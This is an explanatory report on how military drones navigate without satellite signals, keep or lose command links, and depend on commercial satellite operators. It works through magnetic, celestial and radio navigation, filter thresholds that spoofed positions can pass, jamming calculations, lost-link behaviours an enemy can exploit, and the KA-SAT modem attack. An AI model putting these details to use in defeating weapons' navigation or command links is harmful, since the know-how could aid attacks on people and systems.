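Magnetic navigation finds an aircraft's position by matching magnetometer readings taken along the route to a map of magnetic anomalies, the small local variations that rocks in the Earth's crust add to the main magnetic field. Anomalies typically amount to 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometres, while the main field measures 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla. The method works in darkness, in cloud and over open sea, and would be very hard for an enemy to jam or spoof. The main difficulty is that the aircraft's own magnetic interference can be 100 to 1,000 times stronger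 than the anomalies, so software has to model this interference and subtract it.

Muradoğlu and colleagues work for Q-CTRL, the Australian company that makes the system they tested. They compared it with their inertial unit on more than 6,700 kilometres of flights in February 2025, after trials in a rented van the previous November. These are some of their results:

| Trial | Help from speed sensors | Inertial error at the end | Magnetic error at the end |
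|---|---|---|---|
| 365 km flight at 1,100 m | Airspeed only | 19.3 km | 515 m |
| 365 km flight at 1,100 m | Velocity in three dimensions | 319 m | 22 m |
| 580 km flight at about 5,200 m | Airspeed only | 40 km | 2 km |
| 18 km drive in a van | None | 1.2 km | 180 m |

The first row is a better guide to a weapon without satellites than the 22-metre result that the company advertises. Muradoğlu and colleagues say that an aircraft without satellite navigation would have only its airspeed sensors. Accuracy of a few hundred metres is also consistent with a larger American campaign, in which Acubed, an Airbus subsidiary, flew a rival system called AQNav for 150 hours between 200 airports. Acubed's *Magnetic Navigation at Scale* gives a best accuracy of under 74 metres, while Notebookcheck reports that the system was within 0.34 miles (about 550 metres) 64% of the time.

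The newest tests are closer to military use. In June 2026 Honeywell and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, flew a magnetic navigation system on a passenger jet over the Pacific. DefenseScoop's *DIU, Honeywell Aerospace flight-test quantum sensing technology for aircraft navigation* reports that after four hours and 23 minutes the system had improved accuracy by 89% compared with traditional backups. This figure is relative, so an 89% cut in an error of 19 kilometres would still leave an error of about two kilometres.

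The same summer, Northrop Grumman flew AQNav on Lumberjack, an expendable drone that can serve as a one-way attack weapon. AQNav's maker called this the first reported pairing of magnetic and visual navigation on such a weapon (D'Urso, 2026, *Northrop Grumman and SandboxAQ Explain How Lumberjack Is Preparing for GPS-Denied Operations*). A branch of the US military is preparing to test several Lumberjacks, according to Shephard's *US military plans multi-UAV trials with Northrop Grumman quantum-navigated Lumberjack*.

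### Steering by the stars

At any given moment, each star is directly above one known point on Earth. By measuring the angle between a star and the vertical, a drone can place itself on a circle around that point. Measuring a second star narrows this to two possible positions, and a third shows which is correct. The drone needs a star catalogue, an accurate clock (an error of one second shifts the result by about 460 metres at the equator) and a clear night sky.

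Celestial navigation also requires knowing exactly which way is down. Teague and Chahl (2024) note in *An Algorithm for Affordable Vision-Based GNSS-Denied Strapdown Celestial Navigation* that an error of one degree in the aircraft's measured tilt shifts the calculated position by about 100 kilometres, and that cheap autopilots are often wrong by several degrees. Older aircraft such as the SR-71 spy plane solved this with stabilised telescopes, which gave positions to within 0.3 nautical miles for up to ten hours but were heavy and bulky.

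Teague and Chahl bolted a small camera to a drone with a four-metre wingspan and flew it in full circles. When the drone circles, a fixed tilt error produces a ring of wrong positions around the true one, and their average lies near the centre. Averaging reduced the error to within four kilometres. The autopilot's GPS receiver stayed on throughout for safety, so the test did not fully reproduce flight without satellites.

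City lights also make celestial navigation harder by hiding the fainter stars. *UAV Celestial Navigation with Light Pollution Adaptation* (Seth, 2025) describes software that adjusts its star catalogue to the number of visible stars. Its median error on 200 artificial images was 6.8 kilometres. Fixes of that accuracy are too coarse for finding a target, but they would stop an inertial unit from drifting without limit on a long flight over the sea.

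### Radio from the ground and from low orbit

A receiver can time signals from ground transmitters at known locations much as it does those from satellites. Dense networks of local beacons can give positions to within centimetres or decimetres, but someone has to install and calibrate them, and the receiver needs a clear line of sight. Long-wave systems such as eLoran use powerful transmitters to cover far larger areas, and with local corrections they are accurate to roughly 10 to 20 metres. China has a national eLoran system and a 20,000-kilometre fibre network to back up BeiDou, according to The Cipher Brief.

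Television masts and mobile phone towers can serve as beacons too. An enemy can jam or imitate any of these signals, or bomb the transmitters. Beacons are therefore more useful for defending a country's own territory than for guiding a drone across someone else's.

A receiver can also work out its position from the signals of communication satellites in low orbit. These satellites are much closer than GPS satellites, so their signals arrive stronger, and they cross the sky quickly, which gives the receiver many angles in a short time. The receiver doesn't need the operator's cooperation, because it can measure how a signal's frequency changes as the satellite passes. Zanirato, Curzio and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Pilot Estimation on LEO Satellite Signals for Enhanced SOP Navigation*, used Starlink signals in this way for ten minutes and located their receiver to within about 268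 metres.

Timing the signals can give much better positions, but Starlink's clocks are too irregular for a receiver to do this alone. In *Toward Pseudorange-Based PNT with Starlink*, Morgan, Komodromos and colleagues (2026) placed a reference station at a known point in Austin, Texas, to measure the satellites' timing errors and send corrections to a second receiver. The second receiver's horizontal position was accurate to within 2.33 metres with 95% confidence. However, this receiver was stationary and had a high-quality clock, and it could not produce an instant fix because it used one satellite at a time.

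The clock errors can differ from one beam to the next, and each beam covers an area only about 20 kilometres across. An outside party would therefore need a reference station in every such area, which is not feasible over enemy territory. A service run by SpaceX itself is more realistic, and the experiment was meant to imitate one. SpaceX's terminals already estimate their own position to within about 20 metres, but the company has withdrawn users' access to that estimate.

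### How a filter combines the sources

Navigation software usually merges its sources with some version of a Kalman filter. The filter holds an estimate of the position and an estimate of how wrong it is likely to be. While the drone relies on its inertial unit, the likely error grows. When a fix arrives, the filter moves its estimate towards it. In one dimension:

*x*ₙₑᵥ = *x* + *K*(*z* − *x*), with *K* = *σ*² / (*σ*² + *r*²)

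where

- *x* is the position estimated so far, and *σ* is its likely error;
- *z* is the position from the new fix, and *r* is its likely error;
- *x*ₙₑᵥ is the updated position.

If the inertial estimate has a likely error of 100 metres and a camera fix has one of 10 metres, *K* is 0.99, so the new estimate is almost exactly the position given by the camera fix. A fix with a likely error of 300 metres would move the estimate only a tenth of the way towards the fix. Sharma sets *r* for each camera fix according to how well the images matched, which cut the error by 11% compared with using a fixed value.

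The filter can also reject a fix. The difference between *x* and *z* should usually be no more than about √(*σ*² + *r*²), which is 100 metres in the first example. A common rule is to discard any fix that differs by more than three times that. A spoofed GPS position five kilometres away would fail this test, but one 200 metres away would pass. The test gets weaker the longer the drone has flown on its inertial unit. Once *σ* has grown to two kilometres, the filter will accept the position five kilometres away.

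Adding navigation sources helps only if their errors are independent. If a drone matches photographs and terrain heights to maps that share the same 50-metre shift, the two position fixes will agree. The navigation filter will then assign more confidence to a wrong position and may reject a third source that is correct.

Designers can easily build in such overlaps by accident. In Sharma's system, one inertial unit supplies both the camera's motion tracking and the filter. The Erding drone used the same compass to align its height map with north and to steer its candidate positions. A Starlink positioning service would probably, at least at first, take its satellites' orbits and time from GPS. Receivers in orbit have about 30 dB more protection against jammers on the ground, but a failure of GPS itself could still affect them. In a report quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the National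 Security Space Association calls for at least two or three sources with "markedly different failure modes".

### The Belfer Center's layered design

The Belfer Center paper proposes that American drones carry four navigation methods. A drone would start with camera matching, then fall back to terrain matching, magnetic navigation and finally its inertial unit alone, switching whenever confidence in the current method fell below a threshold. The paper criticises the Pentagon for buying particular sensors without specifying how a whole drone must perform under jamming. It recommends including such requirements in all relevant programmes by the 2027 fiscal year, along with open interfaces so that companies can compete to supply a single navigation layer.

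The paper illustrates the idea with a simulation that runs in a web browser. It assigns an accuracy of about 6 metres to the camera, 28 metres to terrain matching and 95 metres to magnetic navigation. In the published run, a simulated drone flew 25 kilometres across Pratas Atoll in the South China Sea under complete cloud cover, so the camera contributed nothing. Terrain matching supplied a fix at 31 of 44 checkpoints and magnetic navigation at 10, so the drone had to coast without a fix at only three. The median error was 21 metres.

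The paper states that this is not a flight test and that its accuracy figures are targets. Even so, the run is weaker evidence than it looks. The program gives terrain matching a 78% chance of success at each checkpoint and magnetic navigation 88%, so at least one should succeed about 97% of the time whatever the design's merits. Pratas is also an odd place to rely mainly on terrain matching, since it is a low coral island beside a wide lagoon, and the paper warns that the method performs poorly over flat ground.

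Switching between methods one at a time has a more basic weakness. If the camera matches the wrong place with high confidence, the drone never checks that match against the methods lower in the order. A filter that compares all the available sources might detect the error. Carrying several different methods still makes sense, because cloud, flat ground and poor magnetic maps rarely coincide, but the simulation does not show how well a real drone would switch between them.

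### Maps, visibility and cost

Most of these substitutes depend on a stored map, which can become outdated as war changes the terrain. In *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation*, Gao, Xing and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone that had to reach a known goal from an unknown starting position, using only a camera and an old map. Their method, which keeps many candidate positions, succeeded 91% of the time when the map was mildly out of date and 60% of the time when a disaster had destroyed buildings and other landmarks. The success rate of a more conventional method, which commits to a single position, fell from 51% to 8%. The conventional method could also fly the drone along a wrong route without detecting any error.

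Detours to look for better landmarks did not help in these tests, because the ground within reach was about as easy to match to the map as the ground on the direct route. A real drone should do better, because the simulated ones did not use inertial sensors to track their position. But the tests also assumed that nobody had tampered with the map, and an enemy who did so through an update could do more damage than an outdated map does.

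Magnetic maps age slowly, but they are coarse. Public global maps have a resolution of about three kilometres, cover the oceans poorly and include surveys made before satellite navigation, which can contain large errors. A strong solar storm can also temporarily hide the magnetic anomalies used for navigation.

Experts interviewed for Breaking Defense's *No silver bullet* (2024) said that every alternative to GPS involves a trade-off between size, weight, power and cost. Q-CTRL's magnetometer head weighs only about 70 grams, but the smallest complete set of magnetometers and electronics the company describes takes up 4.2 litres, and the inertial unit in its trials was of a grade too expensive for most expendable weapons. A camera and a small computer are far cheaper, so visual matching is the most likely choice for mass-produced drones, even though it is less reliable in cloud, in darkness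 and over ground that has changed.

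## Command links and what a weapon does when the link is lost

A drone with good backup navigation can still lose contact with its crew. The command link carries orders to the drone and video back to the crew, and either direction can fail while the other still works. The link can use radio, satellites or optical fibre, and the choice affects how far away the crew can be, how quickly the drone responds and how an enemy can interfere.

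### Radio, satellites and fibre

The simplest link is a direct radio connection between a ground antenna and the drone. It adds almost no delay and can carry live video, but the curve of the Earth limits its range. For antennas at heights *h*₁ and *h*₂, in metres, the greatest distance in kilometres over flat ground is about

*d* ≈ 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

A crew with an antenna on a ten-metre mast can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from up to 54 kilometres away. If the drone descends to five metres, the limit falls to 22 kilometres, and hills, trees and buildings reduce it further. Pilots can therefore lose the video feed in the last seconds of an attack even without jamming.

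A second drone flying higher can relay the signals. In a mesh network every drone can relay for the others, so messages can take another route if one drone drops out. According to KI Insights, an analysis centre in Kyiv, Russia has used mesh networks to extend its control of drones to 175 kilometres (Militarnyi, *KI Insights*, 2026). By the formula above, two relay drones at 100 metres would be enough to cover that distance over flat ground. But each relay is one more transmitter for the enemy to find, jam or shoot down. Relaying also uses capacity. If all the drones share one frequency, a message that passes through two relays occupies the channel three times.

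Satellites remove the horizon problem. A geostationary satellite circles 35,786 kilometres above the equator at the speed of the Earth's rotation, so it stays over one spot and can connect a drone to a crew on another continent. The drone's video has to travel up to the satellite and down to the crew, and the crew's order then travels up and down again. These four legs take at least

*t* = 4 × 35,786 / 299,792 ≈ 0.48 seconds

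If the satellite is low in the sky for both the drone and the crew, the delay is nearer 0.56 seconds, and processing adds more. At 200 km/h a drone flies about 27 metres between filming something and receiving the crew's response, even if the crew reacts instantly. The delay hardly matters in cruising flight, but it makes it difficult to land or to hit a moving car. American Reaper crews have traditionally left take-off and landing to a second crew at the airfield, who use a direct radio link.

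Low-orbit satellites such as Starlink's fly at roughly 550 kilometres. A round trip between operator and weapon covers that distance four times, which takes a signal about seven milliseconds. The network on the ground raises the total to a few tens of milliseconds, which is short enough for steering by video. The satellites are also 65 times closer than geostationary ones, so a small flat antenna can carry a lot of data. But each satellite stays in view for only a few minutes, so continuous service needs hundreds or thousands of them. Few militaries own such a network, so most must rely on a company that can restrict the service.

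Fibre-optic drones replace the radio link with a thin glass cable that unreels behind them. An enemy cannot jam this link from a distance or detect it by radio reconnaissance. *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic models now make up 70% of the drones the Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

The main drawback is the cable. Dekoder's *Glasfaser-Drohne* (2026) notes that the drone has to carry the spool, which limits its range and payload. Manufacturers are trying to raise these limits. In July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence adviser known as Flash, described a Russian winged drone on fibre with a planned range of 50 kilometres and a warhead of up to ten kilograms. InternetUA's *Ворог випробовує новий дрон-"невидимку" на оптоволокні* (2026) relays his view that the clear picture would let pilots fly it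 low around obstacles, where radar has trouble detecting it. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) says that by November Beskrestnov was reporting wider use of fibre-controlled Molniyas, cheap winged attack drones, on several parts of the front.

Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km*, reports that a Chinese manufacturer offers 100-kilometre reels of fibre on the Russian market, but this does not establish that anyone has flown an attack over that distance. A long cable can snag or snap, and unlike a jammed radio link, a broken fibre will not recover later in the flight.

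The table compares the options. The delays are for the signal's journey there and back, without processing unless stated.

| Link | Range | Delay | Capacity | Ease of detection | Resistance to jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | Tens of kilometres for a low drone | 0.3 ms at 50 km | Live video | Easy: the crew and the drone both transmit | Weakens as the drone nears the jammer |
| Relay drones or mesh | 175 km reported | 1.2 ms at 175 km, plus time at each relay | Live video, but relays share it | Easy: more transmitters | Better, because messages can change route |
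| Geostationary satellite | Intercontinental | 480 to 560 ms | Live video with a large enough dish | Harder from the ground, because the beam points upwards | Good at the drone, but a jammer can aim at the satellite's fixed position |
| Low-orbit satellites | Global where the operator provides service | At least 7 ms; tens in practice | High | Harder from the ground | Good, because the drone keeps changing satellites |
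| Fibre-optic cable | Up to 50 km planned; 100 km reels on sale | 0.5 ms at 50 km | Very high | No radio signal; radar, eyes and ears still work | Radio jamming has no effect |

### Why orders can survive when video does not

Command links start from a much stronger position than satellite navigation. The one-watt jammer that can block GPS from ten kilometres away only equals the signal from a one-watt command transmitter at the same distance. The difficulty is that an attack drone flies away from its crew and often towards the jammer. If both transmitters have the same power, the jammer's advantage at the drone is

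*J*/*S* = (*D*/*d*)²

where *D* is the drone's distance from its crew and *d* its distance from the jammer. At ten kilometres from the crew and one from the jammer, the jammer is 100 times stronger, or 20 dB.

A radio can overcome this by spreading each bit over many code steps, as GPS does. Suppose the crew sends orders at 1,000 bits a second with a code of 20 million steps a second. The drone's receiver then matches 20,000 steps for each bit, which strengthens the order by 43 dB relative to noise-like jamming and leaves it well above the one-watt jammer's signal. Video at five million bits a second would have only four steps per bit, a gain of 6 dB.

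A short order to turn back can therefore get through jamming that would prevent a crew from piloting a drone by video over the same channel. Video from the drone has one advantage, because its receiver is with the crew and may be far from the jammer. Cheap drone radios often have far less protection than this example assumes, and they stay on well-known frequencies.

### How the KA-SAT attackers cut off a satellite service

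Jamming is only one way to block a link. *NATO's Mission-Critical Space Capabilities Under Threat* (Vollmer, 2021) distinguishes electronic attacks, which interfere with a radio signal, from cyberattacks, which target the data and the systems that handle it, including ground stations, landlines and user terminals.

The standard example is the attack on KA-SAT, a broadband satellite owned by the American company Viasat, on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes how intruders entered through a badly configured remote-access gateway and reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems. From there they sent management commands to a large number of modems at once, overwriting data in the modems' memory so that they could no longer connect. Other modems, in Ukraine, flooded the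 service with traffic that kept legitimate users off it, but the satellite itself was undamaged.

The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports a later talk by Viasat's security chief, who said 40,000 to 45,000 modems were knocked offline. Viasat's overview said the company had found no evidence that the attackers used the normal process for updating modem software, but according to the later account, they reached a server that delivered software updates and used it to send destructive code. The security chief also said the company still did not know how the attackers first got into the gateway.

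The military effect is uncertain too. American and European officials said the attack was meant to weaken Ukrainian government and military communications. Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* lists a Reuters headline that quotes a Ukrainian official on a "huge loss in communications". Yet Viasat says the attack hit a consumer service and did not affect its own government customers on the satellite. Neither Viasat nor The Record mentions a weapon that lost its command link.

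However, the method used in the KA-SAT attack would work against weapons that used such a service. Stronger radio signals or better antennas would not have helped the KA-SAT customers, because the harmful commands came from the network's genuine management system. One intrusion also disabled thousands of terminals of the same type.

### Finding the transmitter

An enemy who cannot read or block a link may still be able to locate the transmitter. Two receivers some distance apart each measure the direction of the signal, and the transmitter lies where the two lines cross. At a distance of ten kilometres, an error of two degrees puts a line off by about 350 metres, which is still accurate enough to send a reconnaissance drone to look for the crew's antenna. Several receivers can be more accurate by comparing the signal's arrival times, because a timing error of a tenth of a microsecond corresponds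 to only 30 metres.

Confirmed cases are scarce because armies seldom explain how they found a position they attacked. Their equipment choices offer indirect evidence. Beskrestnov said Russia's winged fibre-optic drone was designed mainly to avoid Ukrainian radio reconnaissance, and that drones with artificial intelligence serve the same purpose. A crew can also reduce the danger by putting its antenna at the end of a long cable, transmitting briefly or using a narrow beam.

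### Drone video intercepted in Iraq

To read a link, an enemy must receive the signal and understand its contents. In Iraq, understanding the contents was easy because some American drones sent unencrypted video. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*, American forces discovered the problem in December 2008, a year before it became public, when they captured a militant whose laptop contained recorded drone video. Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds* says that insurgents in Afghanistan also intercepted drone video. A senior defence official told reporters there was no evidence that militants had jammed the drones or taken control of them.

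The often-repeated claim that a $26 program was used is less certain than the interception itself. Graham (2009) argues in *SkyGrabber is for porn, not for hacking Predator drones* that the program named in the press could not intercept drone feeds. One of its developers said he had no idea it could do so and that he had made it to capture files other people were downloading over satellite internet. The recordings on the laptop are evidence that somebody received the video, whatever tool they used.

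The repair was slow because encryption meant upgrading several components of a ten-year-old system that connected the drones to ground control, according to AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009). Repairs to many older weapons are slow for the same reason.

### False orders and the disputed capture of the RQ-170

Sending a drone false orders is harder than intercepting its video, because the drone has to accept the orders as coming from its crew. Some civilian drones have little protection against false orders. Shrestha and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker uses a jammer to break the connection between a drone and its controller, then connects a different controller.

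The RQ-170 drone that Iran captured in 2011 is often cited as a military example. By Iran's account, jamming made the drone fly home automatically, and false GPS positions then led it to land in Iran. If this is true, the attackers used the drone's lost-link behaviour against it and did not send it a false order.

Each step of the story depends on the one before. Jamming a satellite link would have been feasible, and an automatic return is a common response to losing one. The spoofing is much more doubtful, because the aircraft should have been using encrypted GPS signals. American officials said at the time that the aircraft had malfunctioned. Iran could also have obtained the drone if it had come down there after a technical fault, so possession of the aircraft doesn't show which account is true.

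### What a drone does after losing contact

Crews set lost-link behaviour before launch, or at least before the link fails. They or the designers also set how long the silence must last before the drone treats the link as lost, and this delay matters more than it may seem. A drone at 200 km/h covers 55.6 metres a second. In a 30-second outage it therefore flies

55.6 × 30 ≈ 1,670 metres

or about 1.7 kilometres. If the limit is 30 seconds and jamming starts when the drone is 1.5 kilometres from its target, a drone that holds its course will arrive before its lost-link behaviour begins. A truck driving at 50 km/h would move more than 400 metres in those 30 seconds. A limit of five seconds cuts the drone's blind flight to about 280 metres, but then a brief pass behind a hill could end the mission.

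Returning to base is an obvious choice for a reusable drone that loses its link, and it moves the weapon away from people the operator can no longer see. But it also lets an enemy protect an area by jamming the link, which turns every drone back. An enemy can also follow a returning drone to its launch site. The return relies on navigation, which the same enemy may be jamming, and on software that crews rarely test under real conditions. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link over Maryland and flew into restricted airspace near Washington because a software fault prevented its programmed return. The crew later regained control.

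Circling in place gives the crew time to restore contact, so it works well for short outages. But a drone flying a regular circle is easy to shoot down, and an enemy can keep jamming the link until the drone runs low on fuel and has to switch to a second behaviour.

Landing may save a drone that has lost its link. Shrestha and colleagues describe emergency procedures for finding the safest landing, given nearby buildings, aircraft and people, and these procedures may also delete sensitive flight data. If the drone lands intact in enemy territory, the other side can recover its radio, its recognition software and perhaps its encryption keys. Deleting the data helps only if the drone does it before the enemy recovers the aircraft.

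Self-destruction prevents capture, but it lets an enemy destroy drones just by jamming them, and a fault in the crew's own radio would also destroy them. The warhead or wreckage falls on whoever is below. A military with other aircraft nearby can instead decide case by case whether to destroy a drone, as the US Air Force did in September 2009, when it shot down one of its own Reapers over northern Afghanistan after the crew lost control of it.

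If the drone instead continues to a target the crew has already chosen, jamming the link no longer protects that target. Continuing makes most sense against a fixed target, such as a bridge or a fuel depot. But the crew cannot call off the attack if civilians enter the area or a ceasefire begins, and a spoofed position can make the drone hit somewhere else.

The most consequential option is for the weapon to search for new targets. A drone that a human has been operating then selects and engages targets by itself, when nobody can stop it. Under the GGE chair's reading, the drone would count as autonomous from the start. Where the search begins depends on where the link fails. An enemy could jam the drone over a field of decoys, and accidental interference from friendly jammers could start a search near friendly troops. Limiting the search area may not help, because jammers often attack navigation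 and command links together.

For weapons that select targets themselves, the effect of a lost link also depends on whether an attack needs approval or goes ahead unless the crew cancels it. Losing the link prevents an attack that needs approval, but leaves the crew unable to cancel one that doesn't.

### How encryption and authentication protect orders

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption alone does not prove who sent the message. With some methods, an attacker can alter parts of a scrambled order without reading it, and with any method, an attacker can record an order and transmit it again later.

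Authentication deals with both problems. As in Galileo's OSNMA, each message carries a short tag, but here the receiver already holds the key:

*T* = *F*(*K*, *n*, *m*)

where

- *T* is the tag sent along with the order;
- *F* is a public mathematical function;
- *K* is a secret key that the crew and the drone share;
- *n* is a counter that rises by one with each order;
- *m* is the order itself.

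The drone performs the same calculation and carries out the order only if the tags match. Changing a single bit of the order changes the tag unpredictably, so an attacker without the key has to guess the new tag. For a 128-bit tag, the chance of guessing correctly is one in 3.4 × 10³⁸. The drone also rejects any order whose counter is no higher than that of the last order it accepted, so replaying a recording of an earlier order has no effect.

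Encryption and authentication do not stop jamming, and an encrypted transmission still reveals its sender's location. They also fail if an attacker controls the crew's own equipment, which will then add valid authentication tags to false orders. If every drone in a fleet uses the same key, capturing one drone can expose all of them. Giving each drone a separate key for each mission limits the damage but takes more preparation.

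Systems can distribute such keys with public-key cryptography, in which each party publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. Two parties can then agree on a shared secret over an open channel. Public-key cryptography also provides digital signatures, which equipment uses to check that new software comes from its manufacturer. Both uses depend on mathematical problems that experts believe are too hard to solve in practice.

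### The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found these while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. NIST, the American standards institute, has adopted post-quantum standards to withstand future quantum computers. Those standards rest on different mathematics and are not affected. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat. They are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

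The companies had told the US government first. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), which oversees the protection of sensitive US government systems, urged those systems' owners, operators and suppliers to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the agency's existing transition plan already included a 1 January deadline.

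Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms. Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the agency did not specify which systems were affected either. The available information is therefore not enough to tell whether any weapon's command link has become easier to read or forge.

The call for faster replacement concerns weapons. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, describe the accompanying guidance as aimed mainly at the most sensitive classified and military networks and their contractors, and American law counts equipment that is an integral part of a weapon as a national security system. The agency warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to decrypt later. This matters little for an order to turn left, which is useless within seconds, but much more for recorded video or a description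 of what the weapon looks for.

Forged signatures would be more dangerous, because a weapon might accept an enemy's software as its manufacturer's. The agency cautioned that the way equipment verifies its own software can be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that some hardware may need replacing. It also asked for spare memory and processing power so that equipment can take new algorithms later. A maker of cheap drones that last a few weeks at the front can change the next batch, but a missile stored for twenty years may still contain its original chip.

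## Dependence on commercial satellite operators

The company that runs the satellites can cut off a command link even when encryption keeps outsiders out of it. Ukraine steers many of its drones through SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield, the government version. Averre (2026), in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*, contrasts this with buying a tank, because an army may own its satellite terminals but the network's owner keeps technical control over where, when and how the connection works.

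### How an operator chooses whom to serve

A terminal has to identify itself before the network will carry its data, so the operator can keep a list of registered terminals and refuse all others. This stops smuggled terminals from working, but an enemy soldier who picks up a registered one can still use it, at least until somebody reports the loss.

Operators also give different accounts different rights. SpaceX sells Starshield to the Pentagon under a 2023 agreement. Jeans (2026) reports in *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* that Starshield terminals can use both the ordinary Starlink satellites and a separate, more secure set. The price also depends on the type of account. During the American bombing of Iran in 2026, the Pentagon was paying about $5,000 per terminal for the connection on LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that cost about $30,000. SpaceX argued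 that the drones were using the service it sells to aircraft for $25,000 a month. Pentagon officials objected that such a drone needs the link for only minutes or hours, but they paid the higher price, which almost doubled the cost of each drone. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, called this report false and a Pentagon spokesman called it wrong, but neither gave details.

Geographic limits work because each satellite beam covers only a small area, and the operator can withhold service from an area. The operator can set a more precise boundary if it relies on the terminal's estimate of its own position. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Musk allowed Ukraine to use Starlink throughout its territory, including Russian-occupied regions, but restricted its use inside Russia. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had been asking American officials for wider access for weeks. Mykhailo Fedorov,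 a dismissed Ukrainian minister who had stayed in contact with Musk, made little progress either, according to The Irish Times (2026).

The United States may also face such limits. In 2024 Mike Gallagher, then a congressman, told Musk in a letter that SpaceX was withholding service from American personnel in Taiwan, possibly in breach of contract. SpaceX disputed this, as Jeans (2026) recounts in *Exclusive-Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*.

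### Why a speed limit picks out drones

An operator that knows where a terminal is can also work out how fast it is moving. If each position is accurate to 20 metres, two positions taken a minute apart give the speed to within about 2.4 km/h.

Terminals in hospitals, command posts and trenches do not move. A winged drone has to, because its wings produce lift only while air flows over them. The slowest speed at which it can stay up is

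*v* = √[2*mg* / (*ρSC*)]

where

- *m* is the drone's mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity;
- *ρ* is the density of the air, about 1.225 kg/m³ near the ground;
- *S* is the area of the wings;
- *C* is the greatest lift coefficient, a measure of how well the wings produce lift, here 1.2.

A drone with 30 kilograms of mass for each square metre of wing needs a speed of at least 20 metres a second, or 72 km/h, to fly level. If the network drops every terminal that moves faster than about 70 km/h, this drone cannot fly level in still air without losing its link.

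The speed limit is a crude method. A quadcopter can hover, a light drone can fly slowly into a headwind, and an uncrewed boat at 30 knots travels at only 56 km/h, so all of them can stay connected. An ambulance on an open road may lose its link. A military that wants to fly its own drones while such a limit is in force needs an exemption.

Ukraine's special military Starlink accounts were exempt from a speed limit that disconnected ordinary terminals at speeds averaging just over 70 km/h, according to Kirill Lyukov in Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Lyukov runs the drone department of the Serhiy Prytula Foundation, a charity that supplies Ukrainian troops. The exemption was convenient, but it meant that a change to the rules for one class of account could affect drones along the entire front.

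### Coverage disputes in 2022

The best-known dispute over Starlink and weapons concerns a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk described him ordering engineers to cut coverage near the coast as uncrewed boats carrying explosives approached. The boats lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that SpaceX had not switched off the service, because it had never been active there, and that he had refused an emergency request to extend it. Isaacson accepted the correction.

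Reuters has since reported a case closer to a real shut-off. According to Jeans's article on the price dispute, Musk ordered service switched off in parts of Ukraine in 2022 while Ukrainian forces were advancing, and this disrupted a key counteroffensive. A crew that knows where coverage stops can plan around the gap or program a suitable lost-link behaviour, but it has much less chance to prepare when the boundary moves during an operation.

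### The outage that stopped a US Navy test

A satellite service can also fail by accident. In August 2025 a Starlink outage left about two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats drifting off California and halted their test for almost an hour. Jeans learned of this from internal Navy documents. heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* dates the outage to 18 August and places it in parts of North America, while Reuters calls it global.

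The boats were meant to strengthen American options in a war with China. Reuters describes some of them as autonomous, yet they stopped when their shared network failed. Because all two dozen boats depended on that network, their separate hulls, engines and computers did not protect them from this common-mode failure. Drifting did no harm in a test, but motionless boats would be easy targets in a war.

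In earlier tests, in April 2025, Starlink struggled to carry all the data when the Navy ran several uncrewed boats and flying drones together. The safety report also attributed the problems to Silvus radios and a Viasat network system. More connection problems followed in the weeks before the August outage, but their cause is unclear from the documents.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Jeans that Starlink is worth the risk because it is cheap and available almost everywhere. This argument is reasonable for rare faults that last an hour, but weaker for deliberate restrictions. Faults occur at random, while an operator or its government is most likely to restrict service when it objects to what the user is doing.

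### How SpaceX cut off Russian drones

Russia's use of the same network is the best argument for operator control. Russia obtained Starlink terminals despite sanctions, and Militarnyi's *Starlink on Russian Drones* says buyers were reportedly finding the compact Starlink Mini even within Europe. A drone carrying one could send live video from far beyond ordinary radio range.

Ukrinform's *Russia Scrambles to Restore Connectivity as Starlink Restrictions Disrupt Battlefield C2* reports that the Institute for the Study of War found Russian forces were using such drones against moving targets, including trains and Ukrainian equipment on the highway between Pokrovsk and Pavlohrad. The attacks around Pokrovsk disrupted resupply and casualty evacuation, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

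At the start of February 2026, SpaceX and Ukraine's Defence Ministry introduced a "white list" of registered Starlink terminals and a speed limit. *'Don't believe in fairy tales'* (Post, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian deputy battalion commander near Lyman who said Russian drone pilots now had to pass on information by radio, where he could intercept it. These restrictions therefore gave Ukraine intelligence as well as relief from some attacks.

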